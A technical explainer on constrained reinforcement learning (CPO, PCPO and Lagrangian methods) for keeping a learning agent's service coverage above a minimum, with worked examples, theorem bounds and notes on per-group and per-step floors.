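# Projection-based constrained policy optimization for keeping service above a minimum

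## How a minimum service level becomes a constraint on a learning agent

Projection-based constrained policy optimization is a group of reinforcement learning methods that hold one quantity within a set limit while a program, called the agent, learns to maximize another. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error. It observes a situation, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts toward actions that bring more reward. Most published work uses the limit to prevent accidents, but the same methods can keep a service above a minimum, such as answering at least 90% of calls or stationing at least two ambulances in every district. In geometry, projection means replacing a point outside an allowed region with the nearest point inside it.

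A service needs such a limit because an agent can save effort by serving fewer people. If a dispatch agent earns reward for every kilometre its vehicles do not drive, it earns the most by declining every request, and it will tend to learn this through trial and error. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to answer questions using outside tools such as web search, where each call takes time and money. Partway through training, a conventional efficiency reward, which gives more reward for fewer calls, drove their 27-billion-parameter baseline toward making no calls. In *RAST-MoE-RL*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that decides when to match ride-hailing passengers with drivers. They warn that too heavy a penalty on pickup delay can lead the policy to reject distant passengers or hold requests indefinitely. To prevent this, they allowed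 at most 5% of requests to exceed a delay threshold.

A bonus for each request served can increase service but can't reliably hold it at a chosen level. Suppose every trip takes 3 units of effort. With a bonus of 2.9, the best policy declines everyone. With 3.1, it serves everyone, and at exactly 3, every level of service earns the same. No bonus makes serving 90% of requests the unique best choice. If trips differ in effort, the best policy serves those that take less effort than the bonus, so coverage (the share of requests served) depends on how many trips fall below that threshold. If effort includes fuel expenses, coverage drops when fuel prices rise, even though no one decided that it should. A floor is a minimum level of service that the agent must keep even when the effort required changes.

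Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this case for deep learning in general. A fixed coefficient sets a trade-off but does not directly set the resulting level. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Every fixed coefficient they tried either fell short of 70% or exceeded it and reduced accuracy. In another, they needed seven training runs to find a suitable coefficient for removing half of a network's parameters. They accept weighted sums when service is a preference to be balanced against cost, but object to them when the requirement is non-negotiable.

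### The constrained Markov decision process

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. Alongside the reward, the operator defines a cost, which here counts shortfalls in service. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) consists of the possible situations and actions, the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, a reward to maximize, and one or more costs, each with a ceiling. "Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken.

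In the notation of Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J^R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le h .$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward, $C$ is the cost and $h$ is the ceiling. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over everything random, including the policy's choices. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later steps count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, each step weighs 1% less than the one before.

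A floor also changes what the best policy looks like. Without constraints, some deterministic policy (always the same action in the same situation) is always among the best. With a floor, the best policy may have to be random. If all requests are alike and serving each one lowers the reward, the best way to serve 90% of them is to accept each with probability 0.9. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works through a two-state example with the constraint written directly as a floor, and shows that allowing only deterministic policies can reduce the reward by as much as the whole gap between the best policy and the worst. It also acknowledges that random policies are hard to get accepted in practice because they raise questions of accountability.

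Readers from public services will find this literature's vocabulary odd. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call $C$ the "safety cost function", and the usual example is a robot that must avoid a hazard. The mathematics stays the same if "safety cost" is replaced with "missing service". But a robot that stands still rarely hits anything, so idleness is often a safe way to start training, whereas for a service it is the worst possible violation. An untrained or effort-saving policy may well start below the minimum, and how a method recovers from there matters a good deal.

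### Turning a floor into a ceiling

Take "serve at least 90% of requests", with one request per step. Let the cost be 1 for an unserved request and 0 for a served one. Coverage of at least 0.9 then means an average cost of at most 0.1. The CMDP above uses a discounted sum, so the ceiling has to be on the same scale. An agent that misses 10% of requests at every step collects an expected cost of

$$0.1\,(1+0.99+0.99^2+\dots)=\frac{0.1}{1-0.99}=10 ,$$

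which gives $h=10$. Serving nobody would cost 100.

The two scales are easy to mix up. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) defines the average-cost and discounted-cost constraints side by side and uses the same letter for both ceilings. An operator who enters 0.1 where the algorithm expects a discounted sum is requiring 99.9% coverage.

Even with the right scale, the conversion is exact only if the expected cost is the same at every step. For example, a policy that skips all vehicle maintenance might serve every request for 230 steps, then none after the fleet breaks down. Its discounted cost is $0.99^{230}/(1-0.99)\approx 9.9$, which is under the ceiling, but its long-run coverage is zero. Conversely, a policy that misses the first 11 requests and serves everyone afterwards has a discounted cost of about 10.5, which is over the ceiling, even though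 its long-run coverage is 100%.

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023), in *ACPO*, describe the same bias for safety costs, where discounting favors policies that are safe in the short term and unsafe later. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the discounted cost multiplied by $(1-\gamma)$ approaches the plain long-run average, so a larger discount factor narrows the gap. But the bound that justifies the updates of CPO (constrained policy optimization, an algorithm for discounted CMDPs) becomes uninformative in that limit, and they report that CPO does poorly on average-cost problems even with a large discount factor. If a service runs in episodes of fixed length, the operator can avoid the bias more simply, at least in the formulation, by dropping discounting. For a day of 200 requests, the operator can set the ceiling at 20 unserved requests.

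When demand varies, the operator must also decide what the 90% is a share of. Suppose a quiet hour brings 10 requests, all served, and a busy hour brings 90, of which 72 are served. The average of the two hourly rates is 90%, but only 82 of the 100 requests were served. To apply the floor to requests, the operator can define the cost of each step as the number of unserved requests minus 0.1 times the number of requests, with a ceiling of 0 on the undiscounted sum. In the example, the quiet hour contributes −1 and the busy hour +9, so the total of 8 violates the constraint. This cost can be negative, which some theoretical results don't allow. Wachi and colleagues, for instance, assume costs between 0 and 1.

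### Average, per-group and per-step floors

The floor described so far is an average floor, which constrains expected coverage over many steps or episodes. Regulators also set average floors. *Investigation into Royal Mail's quality of service performance in 2024/25* describes a rule from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that required Royal Mail to deliver 93% of First Class mail within one working day, averaged over the year excluding the Christmas period. Ofcom reports that the figure was 75.7% in the year to March 2026. In CMDP terms, the average cost (the share of mail delivered late) was 0.243 against a ceiling of 0.07, a violation of 0.173.

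A floor on average coverage can be met even when one district gets no service. Suppose ten districts make equal numbers of requests. If nine receive full service and the tenth receives none, average coverage is exactly 90%, which meets a 90% floor. An agent rewarded for saving effort has an incentive to neglect the most remote district, where each trip takes the most effort.

This kind of starvation can occur even without a reward for saving effort. In *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Li and Varakantham (2022) simulated a program with 100 people and 10 interventions, such as visits by a health worker, at each of 1,000 steps. An established method that picks the people who stand to benefit most left almost half with no intervention, while 30% received more than 50 each.

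The remedy is a per-group floor, with one cost $C_i$ and one ceiling $h_i$ for each group. If each of the ten districts must have coverage of at least 90%, the CMDP has ten constraints, and together they imply the overall floor. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *CLARA*, do this for a simulated mobile base station that divides its bandwidth among three types of user: video, voice, and ultra-reliable low-latency traffic. The cost for type $i$ is the unmet share of its demand,

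$$C_i = 1-\frac{\min(b_i,t_i)}{t_i},$$

where $b_i$ is the bandwidth it receives and $t_i$ the traffic it demands. Each type has its own ceiling on the cumulative cost.

Measuring coverage by requests is misleading in the simulation, because users who receive poor service leave early and fewer new ones arrive. A neglected group therefore makes fewer requests over time, and a cost that counts unserved requests would fall as people gave up asking. Setting the floor per resident or per place avoids this.

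The minimum for each group can differ from the overall minimum. Ofcom's *Consultation* on the postal service pairs a national First Class target of 90% with a target of 87% for postcode areas. Meeting one target does not guarantee meeting the other. If ten equal areas all reached exactly 87%, the country would miss its target, and the country could still reach 90% if a single area fell far below 87%. For mobile coverage, Ofcom's *Shared Rural Network (SRN) coverage obligations* similarly lists a commitment for the whole United Kingdom alongside thresholds for each nation. One set of thresholds for the operator EE ranges from 75% in Scotland to 93% in England.

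Nine days of full service and one day of none also average 90%, so an average over time can hide a complete outage. A per-step floor rules this out by constraining every action, as in "every district has at least two ambulances at all times". Wachi and colleagues distinguish two easily confused versions. The weaker one limits the expected cost at each step $t$, $\mathbb{E}[C(s_t,a_t)]\le\xi$, where $\xi$ is the ceiling for a single step. An agent that shuts the whole service down with probability 0.1 at every step would satisfy it with $\xi=0.1$. Only the stricter version, which requires $C(s_t,a_t)\le\xi$ at every step with probability 1, is a per-step floor in the full sense.

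Changing the signs turns such a floor into a ceiling, since $a\ge b$ is the same as $-a\le -b$. Winkel, Strauß and colleagues (2024) note this in *Autoregressive Policy Optimization for Constrained Allocation Tasks*, and they also write the shortfall as a cost. For the ambulances, if $a_i$ is the number in district $i$, the cost is $\max(0,\,2-a_i)$ and the ceiling is 0. This cost is never negative, so its expected sum can be zero only if the shortfall is zero at practically every step. In theory, the per-step floor therefore fits into an ordinary CMDP. In practice, methods that estimate cumulative costs from samples cannot guarantee that they reach zero, so Winkel and colleagues treat hard per-step limits as a separate problem.

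Several useful floors lie between the average and the single step:

- A window floor, the choice of Li and Varakantham, gives each person at least $\eta$ interventions in every stretch of $L$ steps. With $\eta=2$ and $L=50$, their 100 people need 200 of the 500 interventions available in a window, which leaves the rest free for efficiency.
- A probability floor guarantees each person a minimum chance of an intervention at every step, one of the options in *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (2021). It protects less than it may appear to. Someone with a 5% chance at each step still has about an 8% chance of receiving nothing in 50 steps, if the draws are independent.
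- An episode floor limits how often bad days occur, for example "no district falls below its minimum on at least 95% of days". Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that a probabilistic constraint of this type is not equivalent to a ceiling on expected cumulative cost. The ceiling can stand in for it at the price of some caution: if the expected number of shortfalls per day is at most 0.05, the probability of a day with any shortfall is at most 0.05 as well.

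Per-step floors also differ in whether they can be checked before the agent acts. A minimum number of ambulances in a district can be, because the number is part of the action. A response time depends on traffic and on where the calls come from, so no formula gives it in advance. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of constraint explicit and the second implicit. Their bandwidth limit of 100 megabits per second is explicit, and their limit on delay is implicit and has to be learned from data.

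### Projection and the three families of methods

A straight line can divide a sheet of paper into an allowed side and a forbidden side. A point on the allowed side stays where it is, while a point on the forbidden side moves to the line by the shortest route, which meets the line at a right angle.

Suppose two districts must together receive at least 10 hours of staffing, and the agent proposes 4 hours for one and 3 for the other. The proposal is 3 hours short. Projection splits the shortfall evenly and yields 5.5 and 4.5. Giving all 3 hours to the first district would also reach the line, but at a distance of 3 from the proposal instead of about 2.1. In general, if the allowed points $x$ are those with $a\cdot x\le b$, the projection of $x$ is

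$$x-\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{a\cdot x-b}{a\cdot a}\Big)\,a .$$

The fraction measures how far the point lies beyond the line, and the maximum leaves allowed points untouched. In the example $a=(-1,-1)$ and $b=-10$.

"Nearest" depends on how you measure distance. For staffing plans, ordinary distance is enough. For policies, Yang and colleagues compare the ordinary distance between parameters with the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The two can lead to different policies.

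Each minimum service level adds a line, and the allowed region is where the allowed sides of all the lines overlap. Moving a point to one line can push it across another, so the calculation gets harder as more minimums are added. The region can also be empty. If each of ten districts must have two ambulances and the fleet has only 18, no algorithm can find an allowed point to project to, because the minimums require 20.

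Three families of methods apply these ideas. Policy-level projection, which includes PCPO (the method of Yang and colleagues) and its relative CPO, replaces each updated policy with a nearby one estimated to meet the floor. A safety layer projects each action the policy proposes onto the set of allowed actions before the agent carries it out. Lagrangian methods penalize each unit of violation by an amount called the Lagrange multiplier, which they raise while the agent misses the floor and lower while the agent meets it.

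Different families of methods suit different floors. Policy-level projection and Lagrangian methods work on expected costs, so they are natural candidates for average and per-group floors, but Mestres and colleagues point out that they generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning. Correcting single actions can give guarantees at every step, but it requires a floor that can be checked before acting and leaves open how to find the best policy under that floor.

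## What one update of CPO or PCPO does and guarantees

CPO and PCPO estimate what coverage a new dispatch policy would give before an operator uses it, based on requests that the current policy has already handled. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) derived the estimate and a limit on its error in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, and Yang and colleagues reused both for PCPO. The two methods differ in how they use the estimate to choose the next policy.

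### Comparing a new policy with the current one

The cost advantage $A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$ compares two expected discounted costs. One comes from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, the other from following $\pi$ all along. A positive value means that the action leads to more missed service than the policy's average choice in that situation. Kakade and Langford showed in 2002 that these one-step comparisons add up to the full difference between two policies:

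$$J^C(\pi')-J^C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $d^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of situations that the new policy $\pi'$ encounters, with later steps weighted less. The same identity holds for reward.

To prove this, let $V(s)$ be the expected discounted cost of following $\pi$ from situation $s$. The advantage of one step is, on average, $C(s_t,a_t)+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. If we multiply each step's advantage by $\gamma^t$ and add them up along a run of the new policy, every $V$ except the first cancels, which leaves the run's total discounted cost minus $V(s_0)$. The average of this difference over runs is $J^C(\pi')-J^C(\pi)$.

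For example, suppose a service accepts every request with probability 0.9, and each declined request adds 1 to the cost. Declining has an advantage of $1-0.1=0.9$ and accepting has $-0.1$. If a new policy accepts with probability 0.88, its average advantage is $0.12\times0.9-0.88\times0.1=0.02$. With $\gamma=0.99$, dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives 2, so the discounted cost rises from 10 to 12 as coverage falls from 90% to 88%.

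The new policy has not been run, so there is no data on $d^{\pi'}$, the distribution of situations it leads to. CPO and PCPO instead use $d^{\pi}$, the distribution under the current policy. This causes no error in the example, because the agent's decisions don't affect which request arrives next. In a real fleet it can cause error, because a vehicle's position depends on earlier trips, and a policy that declines distant requests will leave vehicles in different places.

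Achiam and colleagues bound the error of this substitution. Total variation, $D_{TV}$, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. They prove that the situations two policies encounter differ by at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the policies' average total variation. With $\gamma=0.99$, policies that differ by 0.1% can lead to situations that differ by 9.9%, since one changed decision can affect everything after it. The resulting bound is

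$$J^C(\pi')\le J^C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)[s]\big].$$

The number $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average cost advantage across all situations. In the example it is 0.02.

### CPO: reward and floor together

Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that never exceeds the ceiling, provided that training starts below it and the estimates are exact. The update adds the error term to the estimated cost and requires the sum to stay under $h$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_C=0.01$, the error term is 140 times the square root of the KL divergence. If the current policy has half a point of coverage to spare, or 0.5 units of discounted cost, a new policy with the same estimated cost can differ from it by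 a KL divergence of at most 0.000013. Steps this small make learning slow, so CPO leaves out the error term and instead limits the average KL divergence to a fixed number $\delta$, which defines the trust region. This allows larger steps, but an update can then exceed the ceiling even when the estimates are exact.

A neural network has too many parameters for an exact solution, so CPO solves a local approximation. Let $\mathbf{x}=\theta-\theta_k$ be the change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ at update $k$. The update solves

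$$\max_{\mathbf{x}}\;\mathbf{g}^{\top}\mathbf{x}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{x}+b\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,\mathbf{x}^{\top}H\mathbf{x}\le\delta .$$

The vector $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the estimated reward, which gives the rate at which the estimated reward changes with each parameter. The vector $\mathbf{a}$, in bold to distinguish it from an action, is the gradient of the estimated discounted cost. The number $b=J^C(\pi_k)-h$ is the current violation, and a negative $b$ means there is slack because the cost is below its limit. The Fisher information matrix $H$ describes how strongly each parameter change alters the policy's behavior.

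When a solution exists and both limits bind, it has the form

$$\mathbf{x}=\frac1\lambda H^{-1}(\mathbf{g}-\nu\,\mathbf{a}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the multiplier for the trust region and $\nu$ the multiplier for the floor. CPO computes both from scratch at every update, whereas Lagrangian methods carry the floor's multiplier over and adjust it gradually. For $m$ floors CPO has to find $m+1$ multipliers, however large the network. It then runs a line search, which shortens the step until the sampled estimates meet both limits.

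### PCPO: reward first, then projection

PCPO splits the update into two problems. The first ignores the floor and takes the best reward step inside the trust region:

$$\mathbf{x}_{1/2}=\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}}\;\mathbf{g}^{\top}\mathbf{x}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\tfrac12\,\mathbf{x}^{\top}H\mathbf{x}\le\delta .$$

The second finds the nearest point that meets the linearized floor:

$$\mathbf{x}=\arg\min_{\mathbf{x}}\;\tfrac12(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_{1/2})^{\top}L\,(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_{1/2})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{x}+b\le0 .$$

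The matrix $L$ selects the distance: $L=H$ approximates the KL divergence, and $L=I$, the identity matrix, gives the ordinary (L2) distance between parameters. Both problems have exact solutions, which combine into one formula:

$$\mathbf{x}=\eta H^{-1}\mathbf{g}-\max\!\left(0,\frac{\eta\,\mathbf{a}^{\top}H^{-1}\mathbf{g}+b}{\mathbf{a}^{\top}L^{-1}\mathbf{a}}\right)L^{-1}\mathbf{a},\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{\mathbf{g}^{\top}H^{-1}\mathbf{g}}} .$$

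The first term is the reward step. The fraction's numerator is the estimated violation after that step. If it is negative, the projection changes nothing. In practice, both methods approximate products such as $H^{-1}\mathbf{g}$ instead of inverting $H$, and this approximation adds further error.

Anyone implementing PCPO from the paper should check the scale of $\mathbf{a}$, because Yang and colleagues leave the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ out of the projection problem but include it in their proof. With $\gamma=0.99$, omitting it makes each parameter's effect on cost look 100 times smaller than it is. The projection would then overcorrect violations and allow far too much movement when the constraint has slack. The published method has no line search, but the software library OmniSafe adds one to its version of PCPO.

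### One update in numbers

Suppose a policy has two parameters, with $H=I$, $\mathbf{g}=(1,0)$, $\mathbf{a}=(0.6,0.8)$ and $\delta=0.02$. The trust region is a circle of radius $\sqrt{2\delta}=0.2$. Increasing either parameter raises cost, but only the first raises reward.

Suppose the policy meets its floor with slack of 0.05, so $b=-0.05$. PCPO's reward step goes to $(0.2,0)$, where the estimated cost has risen by 0.12 and exceeds the ceiling by 0.07. The projection subtracts $0.07\times(0.6,0.8)$ and ends at $(0.158,-0.056)$. CPO chooses the point with the highest reward that satisfies both limits, which is where the boundary of the floor constraint crosses the circle, at about $(0.185,-0.076)$.

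| Start | Update | Step | Change in reward | Violation left | Step length (limit 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack 0.05 | CPO | (0.185, −0.076) | +0.185 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Slack 0.05 | PCPO | (0.158, −0.056) | +0.158 | 0 | 0.168 |
| Violation 0.30 | CPO, recovery | (−0.120, −0.160) | −0.120 | 0.10 | 0.200 |
| Violation 0.30 | PCPO | (−0.052, −0.336) | −0.052 | 0 | 0.340 |

With slack, CPO gains about 17% more reward than PCPO. If the current policy meets the floor, CPO's estimated reward is never lower than that of PCPO's KL version. The KL version then ends inside the trust region and on the allowed side of the edge, so its result is one of the points CPO chooses from. The multiplier $\nu$ is about 0.39 here, so loosening the floor slightly would gain about 0.39 units of reward per unit of cost.

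### Starting below the floor

Now let the violation be 0.30. The edge of the allowed region lies 0.30 away and the trust region reaches only 0.2, so no point satisfies both limits. In this case CPO gives up on reward for one update and takes the step that reduces the estimated cost the most:

$$\mathbf{x}=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{\mathbf{a}^{\top}H^{-1}\mathbf{a}}}\;H^{-1}\mathbf{a}.$$

Agnihotri and colleagues derive this recovery step by minimizing the linearized cost inside the trust region. In the example, it leads to $(-0.12,-0.16)$ and leaves a violation of 0.10. PCPO reaches the edge of the constraint set in one update and loses less reward, but its step has length 0.34 and leaves the trust region.

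Yang and colleagues write that CPO's problem becomes infeasible when the current policy violates the constraint. The condition is narrower than that. In an appendix, Achiam and colleagues show that the problem is infeasible only if $b>0$ and

$$\frac{b^2}{\mathbf{a}^{\top}H^{-1}\mathbf{a}}>2\delta ,$$

which means that the edge lies beyond the trust region. After the recovery step, the remaining violation of 0.10 is within reach. If the gradients stay the same, CPO's next update meets the floor and raises reward by 0.079. Its position after two updates, $(-0.041,-0.344)$, is close to where PCPO stood after one.

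The difference grows when coverage starts far below the floor, as it may in a service whose agent has learned to save effort. In the earlier example, where the service accepts each request with the same probability, suppose one parameter $\theta$ sets that probability to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, coverage starts at 50%, and the floor is 90%. With $\delta=0.0001$, CPO's recovery step adds about 0.7 points of coverage at first, and CPO takes about 66 updates to reach 90%. PCPO's first update targets 90% but reaches only 83%, because its linear approximation overstates the parameter's effect. After three updates, PCPO is within a tenth of a point of the floor. A larger trust region narrows the gap between the methods. With $\delta=0.01$, CPO needs about seven updates.

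PCPO's speed carries a risk that this example does not show. The trust region marks how far the estimates remain usable, and here they hold up fairly well because requests arrive independently of the agent's decisions. In a fleet, data from a policy that serves half the requests are a poor guide to where the vehicles will be once the policy serves nine tenths. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) derive the same shortest step to the linearized edge in *CSPO*, using ordinary distance and no reward step. They consider a full jump too aggressive when the gradients come from noisy samples, so they design their correction to remove only a fraction of the violation per update.

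In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) changes CPO's recovery step by mixing in a step that lowers reward, reasoning that less reward also means less cost in the tested environments. With a weight of 0.75 on the original direction, the example gives $(-0.14,-0.12)$, which leaves a violation of 0.12 instead of 0.10 and loses more reward. The original step reduces linearized cost as fast as the trust region allows, so a mixture can help only by compensating for errors in the estimates. In Agnihotri's tests, weights of 0.75 and 1 (CPO's original step) performed best.

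### How large a shortfall the theorems permit

CPO's constraint uses an estimate, so the new policy can miss the floor even when the update has solved its problem exactly. The error bound above limits the shortfall. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) spells out the conversion: if the average KL divergence is at most $\delta$, the average total variation is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Substituting this gives the worst case that Achiam and colleagues prove for CPO, and Yang and colleagues obtain the same limits for PCPO with KL projection when the current policy meets the floor:

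$$J^C(\pi_{k+1})\le h+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad J^R(\pi_{k+1})\ge J^R(\pi_k)-\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_R$ is the counterpart of $\epsilon_C$ for reward.

PCPO's projection problem does not include the trust region constraint, so it takes a separate proof to show that the projected policy stays within the trust region. If the allowed region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), projecting onto it never increases the distance to a point already inside. The current policy is inside, and the reward step ends within $\delta$ of it, so the projected policy is also within $\delta$. KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments, but the proof treats the two orders as equal, which is approximately true for small steps.

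With $\delta=0.0001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the theorem allows the discounted cost to exceed its ceiling by up to about 140 times $\epsilon_C$. If $\epsilon_C=0.01$, the excess can reach 1.4, which is 1.4 percentage points of coverage. If $\epsilon_C=0.1$, it can reach 14 points, so a policy trained to a 90% floor could serve as few as 76% of requests.

At these settings the theorem's limit is also loose. The exact identity implies that one update cannot raise the discounted cost by more than $\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 times $\epsilon_C$, whatever the size of the trust region. For a policy that starts at or above the floor, this is a tighter limit than 140 times $\epsilon_C$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the theorem improves on the identity only if $\delta$ is below about 0.00005. Achiam and colleagues' experiments used $\gamma=0.995$ and $\delta=0.01$, which makes the theorem's limit 28 times looser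 than the identity's. The theorem is more useful in practice for showing how the permitted excess scales with $\delta$, since quartering $\delta$ halves the excess.

The number $\epsilon_C$ is a maximum over all situations, whereas the trust region limits an average. A policy can stay within a small $\delta$ and still behave very differently in a rare situation, such as a snowstorm in a remote district. Computing $\epsilon_C$ would require checking every situation, so an operator can't easily calculate the theorem's bound for a particular service.

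For a policy that starts below the floor, Yang and colleagues prove a second theorem. It replaces $\delta$ in the cost bound with

$$\delta+\frac{b^2}{2\,\mathbf{a}^{\top}H^{-1}\mathbf{a}} ,$$

where the added term is the approximate KL divergence needed to reach the linearized edge. In the service that starts at 50% coverage, this term is 0.32, over three thousand times $\delta$. The permitted excess is then 79 points of coverage even if $\epsilon_C$ is only 0.01, so the guarantee is practically empty just where PCPO has its advantage in speed. The theorem makes the same replacement in the reward bound, and there the proof has a gap. It drops the estimated change in reward on the assumption that this change is not negative. That holds for a policy that already meets the floor, but correcting a violation can lower the estimated reward, as it did by 0.052 in the worked example.

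Operators can protect themselves with a margin by constraining a number somewhat higher than the true cost, as Achiam and colleagues recommend. In their experiments, they added to the cost the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, 20 in the more complex tasks. For a service, the equivalent would be the predicted probability that a request will soon go unserved. A simpler option is to train toward 92% when the requirement is 90%, which gives up some reward at every step.

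Measured in points of coverage, the permitted excess is proportional to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This factor grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the bound becomes uninformative for long-run averages. Agnihotri replaces the factor with one that depends on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. The resulting bound is better suited to a service that returns to normal soon after a bad hour than to one where a breakdown affects the following weeks.

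### KL projection or ordinary distance

The two versions of PCPO coincide in the example with $H=I$, but they differ when some parameters affect behavior more than others. Let $H$ have 0.25 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that the first parameter affects behavior less than the second. Keep $\mathbf{a}=(0.6,0.8)$ and $\delta=0.02$, let $\mathbf{g}=(0.5,1)$, and suppose the policy is exactly at its floor, so $b=0$.

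The KL version moves to about $(-0.044,0.033)$ and raises the estimated reward by 0.011. The L2 version moves to about $(0.113,-0.085)$ and lowers it by 0.028. Both end on the edge of the floor, but the L2 version has moved along it in the wrong direction. It takes the reward step in one geometry and projects in another, so the projection can undo more reward than the step gained. (CPO would gain 0.055 here.)

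This example conflicts with a theorem in the PCPO paper. Yang and colleagues state that the L2 version improves the objective if no singular value of $H$ exceeds 1 and the reward step is short relative to the objective's curvature. For a symmetric matrix like $H$, the singular values measure how strongly it stretches different directions. The example satisfies both conditions, since the singular values are 0.25 and 1 and the objective has no curvature, yet reward falls. Their proof compares two sums term by term, which works only if the terms have the same sign. For the KL version, they require the smallest singular value of $H$ to be large enough. This requirement is sound because if some combination of parameters barely affects behavior, a small KL divergence permits a very long move in that direction, where the linear estimate of reward no longer holds.

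The two versions also stop at different places. On the edge of the floor, the KL version stops when $\mathbf{g}=\alpha\,\mathbf{a}$ for some $\alpha\ge0$, the standard condition for a constrained optimum. Reward and cost rise in the same direction there, so no small move along the edge gains reward. The L2 version stops when $H^{-1}\mathbf{g}=\alpha\,\mathbf{a}$, which is a different condition unless $H$ scales all the relevant directions equally. With the same $H$ and $\mathbf{a}$, it would stop at a policy where $\mathbf{g}=(0.15,0.8)$, because the reward step moves along $\mathbf{a}$ and the projection reverses it. A move along the edge in the direction $(-0.8,0.6)$ would still raise reward by 0.36 per unit of length, so a service would be meeting the floor with more effort than necessary.

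The KL version looks preferable in theory, but the L2 version has a practical advantage. Its projection doesn't use $H$, so a poor estimate of $H$ can't distort the correction. Yang and colleagues found in their experiments that the L2 version kept to the constraint better overall, but its reward fluctuated more. They also construct a problem in which the KL version gets stuck while the L2 version continues to improve, though they caution that this need not happen in general.

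### Several floors at once

If each district has its own floor, each also has its own cost gradient $\mathbf{a}_i$ and violation $b_i$. CPO includes all of these constraints in a single optimization problem. PCPO's formula handles only one constraint, so Yang and colleagues suggest alternating projections, which project the policy onto each floor's allowed region in turn and repeat until it meets every floor.

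Suppose the reward step ends at $(0.2,0)$, one floor requires $0.6x_1+0.8x_2\le0$ and another requires $x_2\ge-0.05$. Projecting onto the first gives $(0.128,-0.096)$, which violates the second. Projecting onto the second gives $(0.128,-0.05)$, which violates the first again, though by less. The points approach the corner at $(0.067,-0.05)$, and each further round reduces the remaining distance by 36%. Progress slows as the floors conflict more directly. When two districts depend on the same few vehicles, the gradients of their floors point in nearly opposite directions and the procedure may take many rounds. If no policy can meet both floors, it goes back and forth indefinitely.

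Alternating projections also don't always find the nearest allowed point. If the floors are $x_2\le0$ and $x_1+x_2\le0$, starting at $(0.5,1)$ leads to $(0.25,-0.25)$, which is 1.27 away, although the origin is allowed and only 1.12 away. But if the current policy meets every floor, none of the projections moves the result farther from that policy, so the final policy still stays in the trust region.

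CPO's recovery step, as Achiam and colleagues give it, covers a single constraint. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026) extends it to several by adding up half the square of each violation and moving to reduce the total:

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\sum_i\max(0,b_i)^2,\qquad \mathbf{x}=-\eta' H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L},$$

where $\eta'$ is a step size. Large violations dominate, since each district's gradient counts in proportion to its violation. If one district exceeds its ceiling by 0.30 and another by 0.05, the first has six times the weight. The accompanying lemma guarantees that the total falls if the step is small enough and some improving direction exists. It doesn't guarantee that every violation falls, so the second district may lose service for a while as the first recovers.

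## Lagrangian multipliers, and how FOCOPS and CUP combine them with projection

Unlike CPO and PCPO, Lagrangian methods penalize missed service with a multiplier that they carry from one update to the next. FOCOPS (first-order constrained optimization in policy space) and CUP (constrained update projection) end each update with a projection but also carry a multiplier, so they share some weaknesses of Lagrangian methods.

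### A price on unserved requests

A Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with one function of the policy and the price $\nu$, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\nu)=J^R(\pi)-\nu\,\big(J^C(\pi)-h\big),\qquad \nu\ge 0 .$$

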